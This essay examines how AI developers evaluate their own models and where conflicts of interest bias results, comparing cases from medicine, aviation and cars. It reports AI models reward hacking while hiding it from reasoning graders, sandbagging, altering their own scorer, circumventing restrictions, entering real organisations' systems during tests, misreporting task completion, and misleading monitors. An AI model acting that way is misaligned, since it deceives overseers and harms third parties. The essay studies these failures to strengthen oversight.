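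Some AI judges do not favour models from their own family, and some underrate their own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared scores given by nine models with human ratings, using 5,364 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their families, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Many of the effects were small, but they could still change a ranking because strong models' scores are so close.

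*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model chose its own answer with how often a panel of three other models chose it. The results differed greatly between small and large models. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answer 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, but the 14B version did so only 2.1 points more often. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer slightly less often than the panel did, 52.3% against 54.5%. With 500 questions, a gap that small may be due to chance. The panel was also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

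This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that models that are better at solving problems accept more of their own errors. The results probably differ because the tasks do, although neither study tested this directly. A larger model may be better at comparing two answers, but detecting that its own answer is false takes knowledge it may have lacked when it wrote the answer.

### When a second model helps

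Microsoft's Critique avoids self-checking by having Claude review a draft by GPT. In an experiment published in October 2026, Song tested when such an arrangement finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the pieces.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, and the difference between that and the mixed pair could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session, so using a different model did not always help.

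The outside models did better on the tutorials, while Claude did better on the code. Some of the outside models' false alarms appeared to be claims that a real feature or tool did not exist, presumably because it was missing from their training data.

Song worked alone and acknowledges the study's weaknesses. A program, not a person, decided which reviews had found which errors. Claude's reviews found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in three runs, and the main comparison used the run that found the most. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared mistakes, because Claude inserted them deliberately and its training had not led it to make them. A second model might help more with errors that do come from training.

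### AI reviewers of AI agents

Models can also check what other models have done. An AI agent working on a long task leaves a log of its reasoning, commands and results, and large deployments produce far more logs than people can read. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models, including GPT-6 Astra, as auditors of logs that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. The best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean logs. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning, so the sandbagging result may not carry over to a model that sandbags unprompted.

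When misbehaviour is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags false. If 1% of 100,000 logs contained sandbagging, an auditor with these rates would find 800 of the 1,000 bad logs and raise 4,950 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be real. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

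Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but very useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic in the example supports this. The auditor would flag 5.75% of all logs, and anyone who knew its two error rates could use that figure to calculate the true rate of 1%, without finding out which flags were correct. The estimate would be wrong, however, if the error rates differed between test logs and real ones.

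An AI auditor's findings can depend as much on what it sees as on which model it is. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an incident report in which Anthropic used an AI reviewer on more than 140,000 transcripts. When the reviewer saw Claude's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of Claude's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was a simulation. When it saw only the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%. METR had a similar problem when it investigated an incident at Hugging Face. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading.

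Some reviewers should see the reasoning, because it can also reveal cheating. In one of the logs, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Reviewing each log twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would take more work but should catch both kinds of case.

People can also catch some of what an automated reviewer misses. In an experiment described on its alignment blog, Anthropic audited three test models that engaged in sabotage. Its automated auditor exposed only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for worrying behaviour.

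### A different model is not an independent organisation

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest models Lu and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the medical models had around 8 billion or fewer. Current models would answer many of the test questions correctly, but that would not make them good at finding their remaining errors. The results on self-consistent errors suggest that greater size alone may not solve the problem.

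Using a rival's model as the checker can lower the false acceptance rate, but the developer still chooses that model, writes its instructions, selects its inputs, sets the warning threshold and decides whether to publish the error rates. In the invented example, a developer that wanted to reject fewer answers could choose the lenient checker and truthfully advertise that 82% of its verdicts were correct, even if another company had built that checker.

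An independent organisation may still rely on a model made by the company it is auditing. METR is separate from OpenAI, but it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help read the logs of OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

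## What can a developer do as examiner that an outsider cannot?

A developer already has its AI agents' logs, its training runs and its users' conversations, and it can stop a release. An outside evaluator can use a developer's model to read an agent's logs, but only if the developer shares them. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published findings that depended on their internal access. Much of what they reported was unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

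### Training runs

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from reward hacking on programming tasks. It could have a grader read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and deduct points for any hack mentioned there. The model could then score better by hacking less, or by hacking just as often without mentioning it. An outsider who tested only the finished model would see fewer mentions of hacking and might conclude that the model hacks less.

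Google had the records to tell the difference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, including Argon. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track actual hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

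Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run done after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process. This suggests the penalty caused the fall. The effect might be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. Outside researchers could run a similar experiment on an open-weight model, but they couldn't have discovered that Google had made this mistake in its own training.

### Users' conversations

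A developer also knows how people use its products. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to use this knowledge to forecast a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies contained unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

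OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance and later compared them with actual use. Across all the models studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 92% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

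The replay also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional benchmark tasks.

The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI also holds the forecasts and the usage data needed to check them, so readers have to trust the reported accuracy.

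Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well an outsider could estimate how often behaviours occur in real use without the developer's usage data. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of them. On average, the estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, so a behaviour that occurred 30 times in 100,000 replies might appear to occur 10 or 90 times. Outsiders usually cannot see the models' reasoning, but hiding it from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

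The estimates' errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure associated with AI agents than for the other kinds, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. One of the six was misrepresenting whether a task was complete. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they worked at OpenAI and had the real rates for comparison. An outside group might have published the same estimates without knowing how inaccurate they were.

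To test agents before deployment, OpenAI could use its own employees' work. It replayed 120,000 of their GPT-5.4 sessions to see how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same situations, and had another model imitate the tools' responses. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Testing that continues after the test

Outside evaluators often examine a model for a limited time before release. A developer can keep watching, and some failures appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it took an hour to find one, so a shorter test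 would have missed the problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence did not. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. The company described the misbehaviour they missed as low in severity but published no counts. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

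The day after this report, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This does not contradict the report, which covered internal use, because the escape happened during an evaluation. But close monitoring of one activity is weak evidence that a company has its other activities under control.

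### Specialist staff and secrets

Freedman and Hadfield, who favour outside verification, accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Anthropic's investigation of its own models gives some idea of what companies can do with that expertise. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during simulated hacking exercises. It disclosed a fourth in September. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

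Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the incidents mainly to this operational failure. The models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this was too generous. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. If the model had acted only because it thought its targets were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it stop. But they made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

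The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh sessions of the same model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggested that the model's reasoning during the incident had been biased towards continuing the task. A search of training data going back to the Claude 4 series found no single cause. An outsider with the model and the transcripts could repeat the first two experiments, but the search also required the company's training records and people who understood them.

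An internal examiner can study sensitive material without sharing it outside the company. Anthropic committed to publishing one lightly redacted transcript and initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. OpenAI reports only aggregate results from its users' conversations. The Frontier Model Forum says that detailed documentation of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. These are good reasons to let developers examine such material themselves, but they don't make the findings more credible, because the same secrecy would hide anything a developer had overlooked.

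Involving outsiders can also create risks. An outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, and the misconfiguration, which neither company noticed at the time, arose from a misunderstanding between them. Outsiders can also have more expertise than developers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or knowledge to test for dangers in highly specialised or classified fields.

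### The power to stop

A developer can act on a finding immediately. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. An outside evaluator would have had to persuade Anthropic to stop the evaluations.

The developer can also withhold the product. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributed the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Astra had done worse than its predecessor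 on two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and accurately reported what it had done.

Giving up a planned release is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence that it takes its tests seriously than a written promise would be. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. One can accept OpenAI's test results and still share Jackson's objection, because a company that sets its own standard can lower it for the next model.

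### What the developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, which sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work, calls its three functions confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

To check a developer's work, an assessor might rerun a test whose result was close to a danger threshold. This may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The assessor might instead review the method and find, for example, that a test meant to measure the ability to make a biological weapon measures only general knowledge of microbiology. Or the assessor might examine the whole argument for releasing a model and look for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

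The forum acknowledges that a review of a test's method cannot catch faults that appear only when the test runs. The open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises was probably such a fault. The forum also notes that a review of the whole argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, and that it covers only one point in time.

To test robustness, assessors choose their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. An outsider's distance from the company helps here, because a team that designed a safeguard may not think of every way to attack it. Irregular built exercises for Anthropic, so its work is closer to supplementation, although Anthropic also counts its partners' work as independent assessment.

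The cases from 2026 support the forum's view that outsiders cannot replace internal examiners. None of the outsiders could have analysed Google's training run or replayed ChatGPT conversations without the developer's help. But the forum also describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors should look. This arrangement suits the forum's members, but it doesn't follow from their better access.

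### Reasons to be honest

A developer's access is useful to the public only if the developer reports what it finds. Developers have several reasons to report, and the strongest may be keeping their customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems needs to know how agents fail, and its lawyers read the disclosures. Shortly after Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein published an analysis for organisations that use AI agents. The firm considered two disclosures in nine days too few to establish an industry pattern, but enough to show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. A developer that hid such an incident from its customers could lose them if they found out.

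Liability may also give developers a reason to disclose. When a model enters another organisation's systems, that organisation may have a legal claim, and a company that knew and kept quiet would probably be in a worse position than one that gave notice. But a public admission also gives potential claimants evidence they might never have found. Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums, but Freedman and Hadfield argue that this kind of insurance market is hard to build while insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk.

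A developer's staff make it harder to conceal problems. Many employees may see the logs of a serious incident, and any of them could later leave and talk about it. Companies also compete for researchers who care about safety and might not want to work for a developer that had hidden a bad result. These arguments are plausible, but the cases here don't test them directly.

The evidence that reputation matters is stronger. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it publicly commended OpenAI for reporting it. One company's disclosure can therefore put pressure on others. But concern for reputation can also affect how a company describes its failures. Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions promptly but interpreted them too favourably. In July it listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. It described them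 as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, a judgment it revised in September.

### Would the public have found out?

Freedman and Hadfield gave OpenAI and Anthropic credit for voluntarily disclosing the incidents. But they objected in *Fortune* in August 2026 that if either company had kept silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure.

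This is too strong for OpenAI's case, as their own article shows. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not count on the incident staying secret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also records a counterexample from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It was running the model without the usual safeguards, which presumably required Anthropic's cooperation, but it did not depend on Anthropic to discover or report the incident.

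Anthropic's four incidents fit the argument much better. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them either, although the earliest dated from January. It had the records but searched them only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed some that had internet access. It found those in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate, and they contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

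That result would be more reassuring if the reviewer were more reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was misleading. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The licensed verification bodies that Freedman and Hadfield propose would need similar access, since a body that saw only the finished models would probably have missed all four incidents.

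## How does a conflict of interest bias a self-audit?

Anthropic's July account of its cybersecurity incidents was, as far as anyone knows, honest, but it was too favorable to the models. This can happen without anyone lying because testing a model involves dozens of decisions with no single right answer, and people who hope for a particular result can favor it in each decision while believing that every choice was reasonable.

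Researchers have studied this problem for much longer in medicine than in AI. A company that sponsors a drug trial can influence how researchers frame the question, design and run the study, analyse the data, select results to report and word the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). An AI developer that tests its own model can influence the equivalent stages of its evaluation.

### Where bias can enter

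Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. It could ask the model multiple-choice questions about control systems, have it attack a simulated network, or see how far novices get with its help. All three tests are defensible, and they may produce different results. A team that wants to release the model may sincerely judge whichever test produced the most alarming result to be the least realistic.

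How long a team searches for faults matters as much as which tests it chooses. If each week of searching turned up a third of the remaining faults, a team would find 56% of them in two weeks and 91% in six. In either case, it could truthfully report that it had fixed every fault it found. Teams may also search unevenly. They tend to recheck worrying results, in case the scoring was broken, but often accept reassuring ones without a second look. Rechecking only the bad results removes false alarms but leaves false passes in place.

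A conflict of interest can also bias how a company decides what counts as passing. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards if its model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks. The model completes 52%, and the team notices that several tasks were flawed, or that 60% would be a better sign of real danger. Either point may be correct, but the team would probably not have looked for it if the model had scored 45%. Committing to a threshold before testing removes this temptation, although the company can still set it too high.

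A developer also decides when to stop testing. In the invented example of 10,000 releases, the disinterested examiner passed 20% of faulty releases. If a developer could repeat that examination after every fail, and luck alone decided each result, 36% of faulty releases would pass within two attempts and 49% within three. Real tests share weaknesses, so the increase would usually be smaller. Retesting is proper when the developer has fixed the fault in between, but a reader who sees only the final pass can't tell whether that happened.

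Developers rarely publish enough to settle such doubts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, some by developers and some by outside bodies, and scored from 0 to 2 how fully each described the circumstances of its evaluation. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only three of the 20 reports scored above 0 for that last item. These scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the evaluation was bad.

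### Publishing the best of many

Selecting which results to publish can create a false impression even if every result is reported accurately. Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants of a model. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, so a single score is right on average. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be too high on average, because it comes from the variant with the most favorable error.

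If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation depends only on the number of variants and the standard deviation of the errors, which measures their typical size.

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true score. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one will do so is about 46%. On tests of danger, where a developer would prefer the lowest score, testing more variants likewise raises the chance that at least one will score well below its true level. Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would still permit about three-quarters of the inflation that 27 allow.

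### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from the results of head-to-head contests. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the votes between them. The leaderboard became an important advertisement for AI companies, and Arena let them test unreleased models privately.

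*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests themselves to find private variants and identify their developers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and the researchers found another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds competing models and had submitted several to Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of that experience.

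To see how much luck mattered, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best of many scores is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would have scored about 21 points too high.

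Arena had a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, which determined the gain. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. By the table above, 11 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible with that many votes. The likely inflation from luck is therefore around 10 or 20 points. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

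Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and Meta's variants presumably did differ in quality. The argument is reasonable if the model voters prefer is also the best for other purposes, but it may not be. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

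The model Meta listed on Arena's leaderboard also differed from the one the public could download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its policy.

Arena and the researchers also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test many variants at once. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025.

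Arena then changed some of its rules. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that May, a score was labeled preliminary if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena also began a public list of retired models and promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had extended the preliminary label to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. A developer that lists a model shortly before releasing it must now confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. However, the 2026 policy commits Arena to releasing only part of its data.

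Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and cap the number of variants. Arena did neither, and developers can still withdraw a variant whose score they dislike. New votes can still correct a score inflated by luck, provided they outnumber the old ones. If Arena pooled equal numbers of old and new votes, about half of the inflation would remain.

Arena is an outside evaluator, but it introduced bias by letting developers decide which of its accurate results the public would see. Nobody has shown that it miscounted a vote.

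### Who pays for a drug trial

The best evidence on how much a conflict of interest changes results comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

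Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated this evidence low quality. The data on side effects were too sparse to show a difference either way.

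The most useful finding for AI is that the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard list of faults that reviewers look for in medical trials, such as a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias apparently came from choices that the list doesn't cover. For example, a company might run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias entered when researchers wrote up the results.

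Companies drop many drugs early and may pay for large trials only of those most likely to work, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing published studies can't fully separate this selection from bias. But the difference is so large, across so many trials by competent researchers, that it's hard to believe good technique is enough to prevent bias.

Openness about methods may not be enough to prevent bias either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials when the full protocol was available and 84% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Favourable trials may attract more citations, so these percentages are probably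 higher than for trials in general.

An auditor who checked only whether an AI developer had run its tests correctly could therefore miss most of the bias. This is a good reason for auditors to define their own measures and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues demand, instead of only confirming that the company met its own.

### Boeing's representatives

In aviation, examiners have often worked for the company they were examining. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before anyone can sell it, but it has relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the work for more than 50 years. Under a programme that began in 2005, Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 employees who acted for the FAA.

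The fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen interviews. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

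The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed all 346 people on board. The committee's staff found several times when Boeing's representatives could have alerted the FAA to problems with MCAS but did not.

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. (Boeing later told the committee that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee's staff replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.) In 2016, another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement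 violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA never learned of the concern.

The most serious omission concerned a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it.

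These employees were not necessarily dishonest, and some of them raised their concerns inside Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The evidence that pressure corrupted the work on the MAX is weaker. The Transportation Department's inspector general found undue pressure on Boeing's representatives in the same period, but none of the cases related directly to the MAX (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA also erred by handing final approval of MCAS to Boeing after first reserving the right to review it.

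A 2021 audit by the same office, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure the representatives were independent enough. This may be the more worrying possibility for AI, because a company can follow every rule for self-examination and still withhold a vital fact if the rules only require it to check that the product meets the listed requirements.

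Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee cited an FAA figure that US deaths per 100 million airline passengers fell by 95% over the 20 years before 2018, while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification. The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and examine new or critical ones itself. But it delegated the review of MCAS, which was new and which it did not fully understand. Congress passed a law to reform certification in December 2020, but Department of Transportation OIG (2024) reported that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

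### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen deliberately cheated by programming its diesel cars to detect the official laboratory test and fully control emissions of nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of pollutants, only under test conditions. The test was strict enough, but Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the test looked like.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, helped expose this without looking for fraud. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, expected to find good examples in the United States, and hired a team at West Virginia University. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. They drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.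 ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that two of the cars were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

WVU Today (2015), the university's own news site, reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxide on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. These measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. The team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers admitted to the cheating only on 3 September 2015, according to a timeline from the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019). Getting that admission took a regulator with power over Volkswagen's sales.

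The outside check was cheap, with funding of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) reports 590,000 affected cars in the United States, so the study cost about 12 cents per car. It was possible because anyone can get a car and drive it where the manufacturer isn't watching.

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently, creates a similar problem in AI without anyone programming it. Even an honest developer can therefore report a result that doesn't hold in use. OpenAI replays real conversations to test its models, which is like testing a car on the road, but OpenAI runs the test itself.

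### Why carmakers can certify their own cars

These cases might suggest that self-certification never works. But US carmakers have certified the safety of their own vehicles for more than half a century. Under a 1966 law, the federal government sets safety standards and each manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet them. The government doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. (Emissions come under a different system, in which a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency first, though that certificate rests largely on the company's own tests. Volkswagen had to get this approval and cheated anyway.)

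Federal car safety standards are mostly specific. One requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to be able to stop within 70 metres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some new cars from dealers and tests them. A manufacturer that finds a violation or a safety defect has to report it and repair the cars for free, and can be fined for delaying. Meeting the standards doesn't generally protect it from lawsuits by people its cars have injured. These risks give a carmaker a stronger interest in not being caught with bad brakes than in passing its own brakes.

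The system is weakest where no standard describes the fault. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position during driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. People at General Motors knew of problems with the switch for about a decade before the recalls began in 2014, and the company's compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. A spot test of the airbags in a standard crash would not have revealed the fault, because the switch would normally have been on.

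Self-certification seems to work when the standard is clear enough that two examiners would agree on whether a product meets it, outsiders can check the certification cheaply without the company's help, and a company that certifies falsely can expect to lose more than it gained.

### Do these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Some claims about AI models are fairly clear-cut, such as a score on a public benchmark or whether a Lean proof compiles. But there is no agreed test for whether a model would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or whether a company's monitors would catch an agent that was sabotaging its research. Developers largely set their own thresholds for such dangers.

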